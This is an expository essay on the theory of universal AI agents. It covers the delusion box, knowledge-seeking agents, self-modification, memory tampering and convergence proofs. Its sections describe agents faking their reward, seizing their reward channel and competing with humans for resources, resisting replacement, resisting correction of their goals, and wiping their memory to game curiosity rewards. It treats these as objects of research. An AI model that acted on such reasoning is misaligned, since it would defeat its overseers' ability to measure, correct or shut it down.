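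The prediction seeker of Statement 3 gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it learns an environment of prior weight $\rho(q)$, because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. A complicated true environment with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ could therefore take about 1,000 errors to learn. If all environments containing a box have a combined weight of 1/16, about four errors are enough to convince the agent that some kind of box exists.

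The agent therefore learns that it has a box long before it understands what lies behind it. Ring and Orseau argue that once the environments with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent will immediately program the box to output a predictable sequence, such as a red lamp in every cycle, so that it can always predict red. "Immediately" is a little too strong, because the agent is then only slightly more than 50 per cent sure that the fake will work. If it already predicts nine out of ten true observations correctly, it may need more confidence before it prefers the box.

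To fake success, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they no longer see the real world. The reward maximiser can fake its reward alone and still observe the world accurately.

### The floor beneath the knowledge seeker

Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker tries to reduce $\rho(h)$, the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history. According to Statement 4, the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". Every environment with a box can produce the same fake observation, so the agent cannot use it to tell those environments apart. This also makes the observation easy to predict, which is why the prediction seeker does use the box.

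Suppose that 1,000 equally likely programs remain and 600 of them contain a box. The agent sets the box to show a red lamp. All 600 programs with a box then output red, whatever their inner environments are like. If the other 400 all predict something else, seeing red rules them out. Any further fake red lamps rule out nothing, so the box cannot get the agent below 600 programs.

If the agent instead leaves the box alone and opens a door, half of the 600 programs might predict a garden and the other half a brick wall. Looking through the door leaves 300 programs, and another test that splits them evenly leaves 150. In Ring and Orseau's notation, fake observations cannot reduce the surviving weight below $\rho(Q_B)$, the total weight of all environments that contain a box. True observations can bring it down towards $\rho(q_b)$, the smaller weight of the one true environment. An agent that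 wants to minimise the surviving weight therefore needs true observations.

### How far Statement 4 reaches

The result is limited to optimal agents. Ring and Orseau define the optimal version of each agent by replacing the mixture in the planning equation with the true environment. The optimal knowledge seeker therefore knows exactly what every action will lead to, and only its score still depends on the original prior. It chooses the actions that would teach the most to an agent that had only that prior. The first three statements, by contrast, concern agents that still have to learn what their environment is.

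Ring and Orseau write only that they expect the learning knowledge seeker to behave like the optimal one. They expected all four learning agents to converge to their optimal versions, although AIXI does not always do so. They had better grounds for expecting this of the knowledge seeker, since Orseau's 2011 paper on the agent contains a convergence proof, according to his interview with Muehlhauser. In their discussion, Ring and Orseau nevertheless go further than Statement 4. They write that the learning agent will avoid constant use of the box, and conclude that a knowledge seeker will not deceive itself with it.

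The argument also relies on a narrow meaning of "use". The floor exists only for programs that replace the true observation with something unrelated to it, so Statement 4 applies only to those programs. A program that recolours the scene or covers one corner still lets through some information about the inner environment. Even leaving observations unchanged counts as running a program, since this is what the box does at the start.

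Even with that meaning, the agent's horizon leaves a loophole. Ring and Orseau's agent counts its utility at a single moment, which moves forward as the agent does. Suppose that this moment is always ten cycles ahead and the only thing left to learn is what lies behind one door. The agent gets the same score whether it opens the door now or in five cycles, so it is indifferent. Ring and Orseau break such ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. If an action that fakes the observation comes first in that ordering, the agent will choose it now and plan to open the door later. It faces the same choice in the next cycle, so it will never open the door. The argument that a knowledge seeker won't fake its inputs therefore works only if there is more to learn than the agent can learn before its utility is counted. Discounting also closes the loophole, because it makes earlier learning more valuable.

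In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) restated the result more cautiously, writing that a knowledge seeker may choose true observations if the box's programs cannot randomly generate all observations with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. The first condition matters because Ring and Orseau's agent is an entropy seeker, so a box that generated random observations would attract it just as a noisy screen does. Every program in their setting is deterministic, so the box cannot generate them. The second condition is needed because the agent learns nothing from an environment it can already predict.

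### Why a known program cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem about mutual information, gives a cleaner argument for the knowledge seeker. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* defines the value of a knowledge seeker's plan as the mutual information between its future observations and the unknown parameters of the environment. This is the same quantity as KL-KSA's expected information gain.

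Let $\Theta$ stand for the unknown inner environment, $X$ for the true observation and $Y$ for what the box shows after running a program that the agent knows. The box sees only $X$, so $Y$ depends on $\Theta$ only through $X$. The information that $X$ and $Y$ together provide about $\Theta$ can be split up in two ways:

$$I(\Theta;X,Y) = I(\Theta;X) + I(\Theta;Y\mid X)$$

$$I(\Theta;X,Y) = I(\Theta;Y) + I(\Theta;X\mid Y)$$

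In the first line, the last term is what $Y$ would add for someone who already knew $X$. That is zero, because a processed copy has nothing to add to the original. In the second line, the last term is what the original would add for someone who had seen only the copy. It cannot be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives:

$$I(\Theta;Y) = I(\Theta;X) - I(\Theta;X\mid Y) \le I(\Theta;X)$$

The agent can therefore never expect to learn more about the inner environment from a fake observation than from the true one. The difference, $I(\Theta;X\mid Y)$, is the information the program destroyed.

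The room from the earlier example, which contains a garden or a brick wall with equal probability, illustrates this. The agent opens the door while the box runs one of five programs. For comparison, the table includes a reward maximiser that receives 1 if it sees a garden and 0 otherwise.

| Program in the box | Expected reward | Shannon-KSA | KL-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the true view | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
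| Always show a garden | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Swap garden and wall | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap them at random, 10 per cent of the time | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Show one of 256 symbols at random | 0 | 8 bits | 0 bits |

The reward maximiser chooses the permanent garden and the entropy seeker chooses the random symbols. No program gives the information seeker more than the 1 bit it gets from the true view. Swapping the two views at random 10 per cent of the time leaves 0.53 bits, the same as the frosted pane.

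The same reasoning covers whole plans. An agent that receives the true observations can simulate any box program, work out what it would have seen with the box on, and take the same actions in the inner environment as it would have taken then. It ends up with everything the deluded agent would have known, plus whatever the box would have destroyed, and can use the extra information to choose better experiments. This argument requires Ring and Orseau's assumption that the inner environment cannot read the program. Without that assumption, using the box could be worthwhile, for example if someone opened a locked archive only to agents that had switched the box on.

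Unlike Statement 4, this argument applies to an agent that is still learning and allows both the world and the box to be random. But as with the noisy screen, the model class must represent the box's randomness as noise. Otherwise $Y$ gives the agent information about its hypotheses that $X$ does not, and the inequality no longer rules out an advantage from using the box.

### Where the protection ends

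The theorem shows that using the box never gives an information seeker an advantage in learning about the inner environment. The agent may still use the box to learn how the box itself works, since that is also part of the world. Suppose the agent already knows the lamp is always green but thinks there is a one-half probability that a box exists. If it sends the program "show red", seeing red means there is a box and seeing green means there is none. This test yields 1 bit of information the first time and none after that, so an agent with nothing more informative to do will try it.

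A complicated box could occupy the agent for much longer. It might have undocumented commands or an unknown rate of misprints, and the agent would gain real information by studying either. As with other sources of information, the expected gain falls as the agent learns. Designers who wanted the agent to study the inner environment may still be disappointed if it finds the box more informative for a while. The word "consistently" in Statement 4 allows for such experiments.

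The agent is also indifferent to permanent alterations of its inputs that it knows how to undo, such as swapping garden and wall, turning every image upside down, or encrypting every image with a key that the agent has. An information seeker will even accept a program that deletes part of the observation if that part is pure noise. None of these changes harms the agent's knowledge, but a person who inspected the altered inputs might find them unreadable.

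The agent becomes completely indifferent once nothing is left to learn, because every action, including every use of the box, then has an expected gain of zero. Its choice depends on how its designer breaks ties, so it might look at the world forever or show itself a red lamp forever. An agent that considers every computable environment may never reach this point, but one with a small model class may reach it early. Once the agent has opened the door and found the garden, it gains nothing from looking again, so it has no reason to keep the box switched off.

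The argument also does not protect the agent from deception by others, because it concerns a program that the agent chose and therefore knows. Suppose someone places a screen painted with a brick wall behind the door, in front of the garden. If the agent's model class contains no hypothesis about painted screens, the agent becomes certain that there is a wall and credits itself with 1 bit of information gain. Information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs before and after the observation, not on whether the new belief is true.

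An agent that considers such a trick possible copes better, because it will value any test that could distinguish a painted wall from a real one, such as touching it. How well an agent copes with deceivers depends on what its model class contains, not on its desire for knowledge. By the data-processing inequality, the deceiver's screen cannot add real information about the garden. But the agent doesn't know that the screen is there, so it may expect to learn far more from opening the door than it will.

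### Can knowledge be faked?

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained the difference between the two agents by saying that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". A reward maximiser can fake its reward by producing the signal that its utility function counts. The inequality makes Orseau's claim precise for an information seeker that knows what its box does. Such an agent values an observation for how much it depends on the inner environment, and the box can only preserve or weaken that dependence.

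Orseau added that he was "not 100% sure" but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. The mathematics suggests a family of such functions. $\Theta$ need not stand for the entire environment, so an agent that wants to know only what is in one room also gains nothing by faking its view of that room. The inequality also has counterparts for measures of uncertainty other than entropy, such as the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong. On average, processing the observations does not make that guess more accurate. All of these agents still seek knowledge, so they support Orseau's broader idea more than they contradict it. Whether an agent with a different purpose can resist the box is a separate question.

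He also warned that seeking knowledge does not mean learning to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal could succeed by jumping into a trap where its observations were always the same, because it would then predict perfectly for the rest of its existence, much as the prediction seeker does with the delusion box. The knowledge seeker assigns no value to jumping into the trap, because its utility depends on what it learns and not on how predictable its observations become.

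Orseau's claim covers only attempts to fake knowledge by changing the environment. An agent that could edit its own memory or code might have other ways to raise its score. The claim also depends on the agent knowing in advance what it will show itself. An ideal agent can work out the output of any program it writes, but a real computer often has to run a program to see what it does, so its own fakes might surprise it.

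### The message and what it stands for

Ring and Orseau begin with an agent whose utility function is the reward signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. The paper concludes that such an agent can never separate a message from what the message refers to. If people send the agent a large reward because something about the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of sending the reward.

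Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the world is, and an agent sees the display through a camera. Its task is to make the number as high as possible. The agent's reward has always matched both the number on the display and the number the camera saw. These two explanations of the reward fit the past equally well but lead to different plans. If the reward depends on the display, the agent has to improve the world, but if it depends on the camera's view, the agent only has to control what the camera sees.

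The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. This experiment may sacrifice little reward. Suppose the display shows 0.5, the paper says 1 and the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1 per cent. If covering the lens has no effect on the display, the expected reward for using the paper is 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.5 = 0.505, compared with 0.5 for leaving the camera alone. The agent tries the paper and receives a reward of 1 while the display still shows 0.5. This refutes the first explanation, and from then on the agent concentrates on what the camera sees.

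The magic box always reports correctly how good the world is, which removes a difficulty that real designers would face. The agent still ends up pursuing the wrong thing, so a more accurate measure of human satisfaction would not solve the problem. The agent does not innately know that the display matters more than the camera, and the designers can communicate with it only through the camera.

Telling the agent in words that the display is what counts may not prevent this. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said there was no clear way to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a rule for choosing actions. ChatGPT and similar systems do respond to written instructions, but Cohen explained earlier in the interview that their training also includes a reward signal that marks some strings of text as good and others as bad.

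An agent using Ring and Orseau's delusion box could sit idle, since nothing threatens it. But after the agent in Cohen and Hutter's example takes control of its camera, something could always damage the camera, such as an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a human who wants to switch the agent off. More energy would always reduce that risk a little further, so the agent would compete with people for every available joule. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

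This conclusion requires much more than the argument about tampering. The agent must be able to gain enough power to defeat humanity, and it must plan far ahead. Cohen and Hutter say their case depends on "a handful of plausible assumptions" and invite researchers to design agents that violate them. Another objection, also discussed in the Hear This Idea interview, is that training a system with rewards may not produce a system that wants rewards. This objection concerns how well the theory describes trained systems. It does not apply to Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser, which maximises reward by definition.

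A knowledge seeker in the same laboratory might also hold the paper in front of the lens once, if it did not yet know how the camera worked. It would then have a reason to take the paper away, because it already knows the number it wrote but can still learn about the world from the display. It would have no use for a camera that was always pointed at a 1, but it might still want to protect a working camera from asteroids and human interference.

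## Could a knowledge seeker cheat by changing its own code or memory?

The delusion box lets an agent change what it sees, but the agent itself stays the same. The theory of AIXI usually also assumes that the agent stays the same. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is computing their thoughts. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that such an agent can still predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs. It cannot represent a blow that changes how it thinks. A real agent's program runs on a computer inside the world, where people, other programs and the agent itself can alter it.

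Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, took a first step by letting agents rewrite themselves in an environment that could read their code but not change it. They asked which agents would accept the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as an offer of more reward than the agent could otherwise get, on condition that it makes itself able to take only one default action from then on. A utility maximiser accepts if the offer is genuine. By the same logic, a knowledge seeker would accept only if the reward were knowledge, for example an archive containing 100 bits when it could otherwise learn only 60 within its horizon. Accepting would not be cheating, even though the agent could no longer seek knowledge afterwards.

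### Code that the world can rewrite

In the second half of their paper on delusion, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The code sits in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs it. Each action now has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for the agent's next code. The environment returns an observation $o''$ together with $c$, the code that will actually run next. With $h'$ for the history after this exchange, the value of an action is:

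$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\xi(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big]$$

The earlier equation assumed that the agent would take the best action in the next cycle. This one uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned code will choose, even if it is a bad one. The utility function $u$ is still that of the present code. An agent that plans this way can therefore foresee that a change to its code would lead to bad decisions, and take the resulting loss into account.

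The agent is now mortal, meaning that the environment can replace it with a program that no longer pursues its utility. For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in each cycle where its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

According to Statement 5, the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Suppose one action is safe and the other makes the environment erase the agent's program for one cycle and then restore it. Over a horizon of ten cycles, always taking the safe action is worth 10, the highest possible total, and one erasure reduces that to 9. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it never tries the dangerous action again. If that action later becomes harmless or even useful, the agent will not find out, and it may even miss information it needs to survive. Ring and Orseau do not write out a new proof of this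 statement but rely on Orseau's earlier proof technique for AIXI.

According to Statement 6, the optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent under two conditions. First, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. Second, the agent can fake its reward and still receive everything else, including its true reward, as information. The optimal agent sets the box to give a reward of 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code survives, so the two agents, which already have the same horizon, also have the same utility function.

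If the simpleton program that replaced the agent left the box set to 1, the reward would continue without the original agent, which would then have no reason to resist replacement. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that they argue from a special case, but they think real reward maximisers could behave like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. They expect the same of agents that are still learning, but they prove neither claim.

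The prediction seeker also becomes like a survival agent if its replacement would pass on the true, complicated observations and make many wrong predictions. But it has to blind itself to fake its success, and then it cannot see threats coming. The goal seeker has a similar conflict, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box.

### Why staying alive is not enough for a knowledge seeker

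In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge seeker cannot be reduced to a survival agent. They argue this using a simpler, surprise-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives a predictable 0 in every cycle. The agent must then survive to be surprised but can survive without being surprised, so its utility function differs from a survival agent's.

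This argument works in their deterministic setting, where a surprise seeker must eventually run out of surprises, but it works less well in a noisy world. A screen showing one of 256 symbols at random each cycle would surprise the agent in 255 of every 256 cycles on average for as long as it survived, which would make it almost a survival agent. An information seeker gains nothing from the screen, so the conclusion fits it better than it fits the surprise seeker.

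Suppose that opening the door to the room with the garden or the wall also makes the environment erase the agent's program for one cycle. The survival agent leaves the door shut, but the knowledge seeker opens it unless it could learn more by using the lost cycle for something else. The knowledge seeker still has a reason to protect its code, because it would run no more experiments if it became a simpleton. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous".

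### Who keeps the score after a change?

An agent that can rewrite its code could also rewrite its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

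| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose future actions | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it then gets a utility of 1 forever. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, that is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no other future can be worth more. The ignorant agent does not consider that a modification will change its later actions, so it sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, and it may damage itself by accident.

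The realistic agent foresees that its successor would stop trying to win at chess, and it judges that future by its present wish to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy such an agent switches to will take actions that the original utility function ranks as best. A successor that acted badly after even one possible observation would lower expected utility, because the agent gives every observation some probability. The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code, and covers only situations the agent can reach.

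Ring and Orseau's equation for modifiable agents is of the realistic kind, because the agent uses its present utility function to score what its next code will do. Everitt and colleagues also list the knowledge seeker, with utility $1-\rho(h)$, among the agents their framework covers. The framework requires utilities between 0 and 1, which excludes KL-KSA in its usual form. However, a finite model class limits the information gain in one cycle, so the gain can be rescaled to fit this range without changing the agent's choices. A realistic information seeker of this kind would not replace its utility function with a constant.

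This protection also makes a realistic agent resist people who want to correct a badly chosen utility function, which is a problem for its designers. The theorem covers only what the agent does to its goals or policy. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it does not rule out the chess program hacking the chessboard to report a win, because this changes the utility function's input but leaves the function itself intact.

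The theorem also requires that the agent know the effects of its modifications, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depend on which modifications it has made. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, a 2020 follow-up about imperfectly rational agents, keeps the second assumption. Most importantly, every agent in the model has a complete and accurate history, so the model cannot represent changes to memory.

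### When the world edits the memory

Orseau and Ring treat memory separately in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, where the environment can replace the agent's record of its past but cannot change its code. The agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. If it would not have, the record must be false.

An environment that alters the agent's record carefully can pass this test. Suppose it repeatedly lets the record grow by ten entries, deletes the last five and changes the last remaining observation. The interaction then continues from the altered record, so all later actions fit it. After 1,000 cycles, the record has about 500 entries, and the environment has altered it about 100 times without leaving a visible contradiction. A reliable clock would expose the missing entries, but the environment could instead replace the whole record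 with another of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that it can do this to a reward maximiser or a prediction seeker infinitely many times, because their behaviour can become predictable.

They argue that a knowledge seeker with a reliable clock can be fooled in this way only finitely many times. If an environment could consistently predict the agent's actions, there would be another environment that responded the same way to those actions but differently to some other action. The agent would never try that other action, so it would never tell the two environments apart. That would contradict the convergence proof for Orseau's 2011 agent, so the environment cannot consistently predict what to write.

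This argument is not a complete proof. Orseau and Ring note that they would also have to rule out forgeries made by transforming the existing record, which might not require any prediction. The result concerns deterministic environments and an incomputable agent. A computable knowledge seeker is more vulnerable because a larger program could simulate it. Even if forgeries occur only finitely often, a single one could delete everything the agent had learned.

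Memory loss creates a further problem for any deterministic agent, because if its memory keeps returning to the same state, it keeps taking the same action. Orseau and Ring construct an environment that resets the agent's memory and rewards it only for taking a different action. With two actions available, a deterministic agent earns 0 from then on, while one that chooses between them with equal probability averages 1/2. A deterministic knowledge seeker whose memory was reset this way would repeat the same experiment forever.

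An agent that knows its memory might be false can treat the memory as evidence about which environment produced it. But it no longer knows what it did earlier or even how many cycles have passed. Orseau and Ring propose averaging over all the action sequences the agent might have taken, with more weight on earlier times. They suspect there is no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

### Learning the same thing twice

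In all these cases, someone else tampers with the agent's memory. The agent itself might also try to fake knowledge by forgetting something and learning it again.

Suppose there are three closed rooms, each equally likely to contain a garden or a brick wall, so there are eight equally likely environments. The agent learns 3 bits by opening all three doors. It then erases what it saw, restores its original beliefs and opens the doors again. The total number of bits it has learned depends on who counts them and whether the count includes the erasure.

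| Scoring method | First look | Erasure | Second look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present agent, using the complete history | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 bits |
| Altered agent, scoring observations only | 3 | Not counted | 3 | 6 bits |
| Drop in entropy, including the erasure | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 bits |
| Divergence of new beliefs from old, including the erasure | 3 | Infinite | 3 | Infinite |

The present agent already knows what is behind the doors and expects to learn nothing from a second look, while the altered agent has lost that knowledge and expects to learn 3 bits. An agent that wants a high future score, whether its present or altered self calculates it, can therefore gain unlimited utility by repeatedly erasing its memory. If opening the doors takes three cycles and erasing takes one, it can collect 300 bits in 400 cycles from a world that contains only 3. This agent repeats the hedonistic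 agent's mistake by a new method, changing the beliefs that the utility formula uses but not the formula itself.

The infinite entry arises because the first look reduced the weight of seven environments to zero and the erasure restores each weight to 1/8, so calculating the divergence involves dividing by zero. An agent that only makes Bayesian updates makes the same plans whether it uses the drop in entropy or the divergence, but the choice matters here because erasure is not a Bayesian update.

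An agent can inflate some measures of belief change without forgetting anything. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) compare four such measures in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, including information gain and the total absolute change in the weights. In the example with three rooms, learning everything at once moves the weights by 1.75, while opening one door at a time moves them by 1 each time, or 3 altogether. The information gain is 3 bits either way. They show that, for a finite class in which every environment has some initial weight, undiscounted cumulative information always rewards a strict improvement in exploration. This result assumes policies that act on the full history, so it doesn't cover an agent that erases its history.

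Ring and Orseau's original utility is less vulnerable to forgetting because it measures how much prior weight remains at one moment instead of adding up gains. After the second look, one eighth remains, the same as after the first, so the agent gains nothing by erasing its memory. But if the agent calculates this utility from a record it can edit, it could write "garden, garden, garden" without opening a door. The remaining weight would still fall to one eighth, though the agent would probably be wrong about what is behind the doors.

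### What a proof would have to cover

There is a good argument that a realistic information seeker would not gain by forgetting. As with the delusion box, an agent that keeps its memory can work out what its forgetful successor would do, take the same actions and end up knowing at least as much. The present agent therefore cannot expect to learn more by forgetting. The argument assumes that memory is unlimited, that the erasure itself teaches the agent nothing, and that the world does not respond to the erasure.

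Even then, forgetting is never the better choice, but it can be equally good. Once the agent has opened all three doors and has nothing else to learn, erasing its memory and doing nothing are both worth zero. If its tie-breaking rule selects erasure, the altered agent will open the doors again because what is behind them is new to it.

Nobody appears to have proved the forgetting case for an information seeker. Statement 7 covers changes to the older knowledge seeker's code, Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers changes to policies and utility functions, and the memory paper covers forgeries by the environment. A theorem would have to let the agent choose what happens to its own memory and specify which beliefs are used to score the result. Wyeth and Hutter also consider it an open question how their favoured version of AIXI, which can reason about agents like itself, would treat repeated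 self-improvement.

Learning systems can also forget without choosing to. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* reports a 2023 experiment in which the curiosity reward for the same starting image kept rising, and attributes the rise to forgetting. One remedy is to measure progress against everything the system has observed. *On Learning to Think* (2015) describes doing this repeatedly as impractical and suggests scoring only the latest trial while retraining on randomly chosen old ones. That helps against accidental forgetting, but an agent that could delete the old trials could still do so in order to learn them again.

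## What has been proved about what a knowledge seeker learns and which dangers it avoids?

An agent can keep its memories intact and still learn little if it never runs the experiments that would teach it something. AIXI can fail like this because it may stop exploring before it has tested a better option. A knowledge seeker's only purpose is to explore, so we would expect it to learn whatever it can. This has been proved under certain conditions, but the same drive can lead the agent into danger.

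### Learning in a world without chance

The theorems use the idea of asymptotic optimality. Write $V^\pi(h_t)$ for the value of the agent's own behaviour $\pi$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^*(h_t)$ for the best value achievable from the same position. The two forms of asymptotic optimality require, with probability 1:

$$\text{strong:}\quad V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0\qquad\qquad \text{weak:}\quad \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big[V^*(h_k)-V^\pi(h_k)\big]\to 0$$

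An agent that satisfies only the weak form may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. Value means reward for a reward maximiser and the agent's own utility for a knowledge seeker.

Orseau proved in 2011 that his first knowledge seeker, an entropy seeker, satisfies the strong form for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter state the result for all deterministic computable environments and say it also holds for the information seeker.

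The proof works by elimination. Suppose the surviving programs disagree so much about a plan that no outcome has a probability above 9/10. Whatever happens, the agent then rules out at least a tenth of the remaining weight. No observation can rule out the true program, so if that program started with 1/1,000 of the weight, this can happen at most 65 times. A 66th time would leave less than 1/1,000 in total. The same reasoning works for any fraction. The agent therefore runs out of plans from which it can learn a fixed amount, and its value approaches the best achievable value because there is less and less left to gain.

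The theorem assumes that the agent carries out its plans. An agent that always plans to open the last door later never opens it, so the theorem needs some restriction on the horizon.

A reward maximiser can avoid an uncertain option forever because a safe one keeps giving the same reward. A knowledge seeker cannot learn the same fact twice, so any alternative to an untested possibility eventually loses its value.

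The guarantee is useful only if the utility function rewards the right thing. An entropy seeker that watches a noisy screen forever and never opens the door is behaving perfectly according to its own utility function. A guarantee for noisy worlds has to be about what the agent can predict.

### Predicting the results of actions not taken

In 2013, Orseau and colleagues proved that the information seeker learns counterfactual prediction in stochastic environments, meaning it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. The main idea is easiest to see for an agent that discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per cycle and whose prior has finite entropy.

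Let $g_s$ be the information the agent expects to gain in cycle $s$, and $V_t$ the discounted value of its best plan in cycle $t$. If one adds up the values of the plans in all cycles, the gain of any single cycle appears many times. It counts fully in the plan made in that cycle, with weight $\gamma$ in the plan made one cycle earlier, with weight $\gamma^2$ in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives:

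$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[V_t]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \mathbb{E}[g_s]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent facing three closed rooms starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. With a discount of 0.9, the values of its plans over its whole life add up to at most 30 bits on average. An infinite sum of positive numbers can stay finite only if the numbers shrink to zero, so the agent eventually has no plan that it expects to yield much information. The average is over all environments the agent considers possible. The true environment has positive weight in that average, so the conclusion holds there too.

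The next step turns a lack of information into accurate predictions. The best plan is worth at least as much as any single action $a$, including one the agent never takes. The expected gain from $a$ is a weighted sum of divergences, and the true environment $\mu$ contributes one of the terms:

$$w(\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a\,\|\,\xi_a)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\xi_a)\;\le\;V_t$$

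With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not go to zero. Since $V_t$ does go to zero, the divergence between the truth and the agent's prediction must too, for every available action. For example, if the true environment has a weight of 1/4 and no plan is worth more than 0.01 bits, the divergence is at most 0.04 bits, so each probability the agent predicts for the next percept is off by at most about 0.12.

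The argument extends to plans of several cycles, with a constant factor to account for discounting. If the prior has infinite entropy, as the universal prior does, one can apply the argument to a large finite set of environments and show that the remaining environments have too little weight to matter.

### Why a reward maximiser may never find out

Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian reward maximiser with Solomonoff's prior learns the value of its own behaviour, but generally not the results of actions it doesn't take. The information it can gain from its own behaviour shrinks to zero, even though it may still be able to learn much from a course of action it avoids.

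*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1/2, while action B gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the other half over all possible cycles, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

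At the start, trying B once is worth about 0.59, on a scale where 1 means the maximum reward forever. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent explores. But if it tries B in cycle 100 and receives 0, the probability of a later switch is 1/103. Another test is then worth at most 102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.46, so the agent stops testing B, even if B starts giving the maximum reward in cycle 101.

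An information seeker in the same position learns nothing from A, because it already knows what reward A gives. Each use of B shows whether the switch has happened, so the agent uses B in every cycle and notices the switch at once.

A bad prior can make the reward maximiser's ignorance even more persistent. For any computable rule of behaviour, Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects the rule to earn more than some small amount. The prior gives most of each environment's weight to a twin that behaves identically until the agent breaks the rule, then gives no reward from then on. If the twins have 99 per cent of the weight and value is measured from 0 to 1, AIXI expects at most 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it will keep to a rule that earns 0.02. While it follows the rule, it gets no evidence against the twins, so their share of the weight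 never falls.

If an information seeker is 99 per cent sure that it will be punished for breaking a rule, about 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. Once it expects to learn less than that by obeying the rule, it breaks the rule to see what happens. It may discover that the threat was empty, or it may be stuck forever in a world where it gets no reward and sees nothing new.

### How soon, and how completely?

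None of these convergence results gives a time by which the agent will have learned its environment. For any date, some computable environment behaves normally until that date and then changes. Leike thinks concrete guarantees about the speed of convergence are probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

The inequality for the values of the agent's plans does limit how often the agent can have much left to learn. In the example with 3 bits and a discount of 0.9, the best plan is worth more than 0.1 bits in at most 300 cycles on average, but those cycles could come at any time. The bound can be much weaker for a particular environment, because it has to be divided by that environment's prior weight. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, it rises from 300 cycles to about 315 million.

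For reward-seeking agents, it is also possible to bound the number of mistakes without specifying when they occur. Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian reinforcement learning with exploration* combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one and proves bounds on sample complexity, the number of cycles in which an agent falls noticeably short of the best achievable value. The algorithm also adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

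Some hypotheses survive however long the agent explores. In the example with actions A and B, an agent that has tried B in every cycle up to cycle 1,000 and always received 0 still gives a later switch a probability of 1/1,003. Similarly, the agent can't rule out in advance that emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday. It can predict accurately without settling such questions, because the theorem concerns the cycles that matter to its current plans. If emeralds change colour in the year 3000, the agent can predict green correctly for centuries, make a mistake when they change, and then correct its beliefs.

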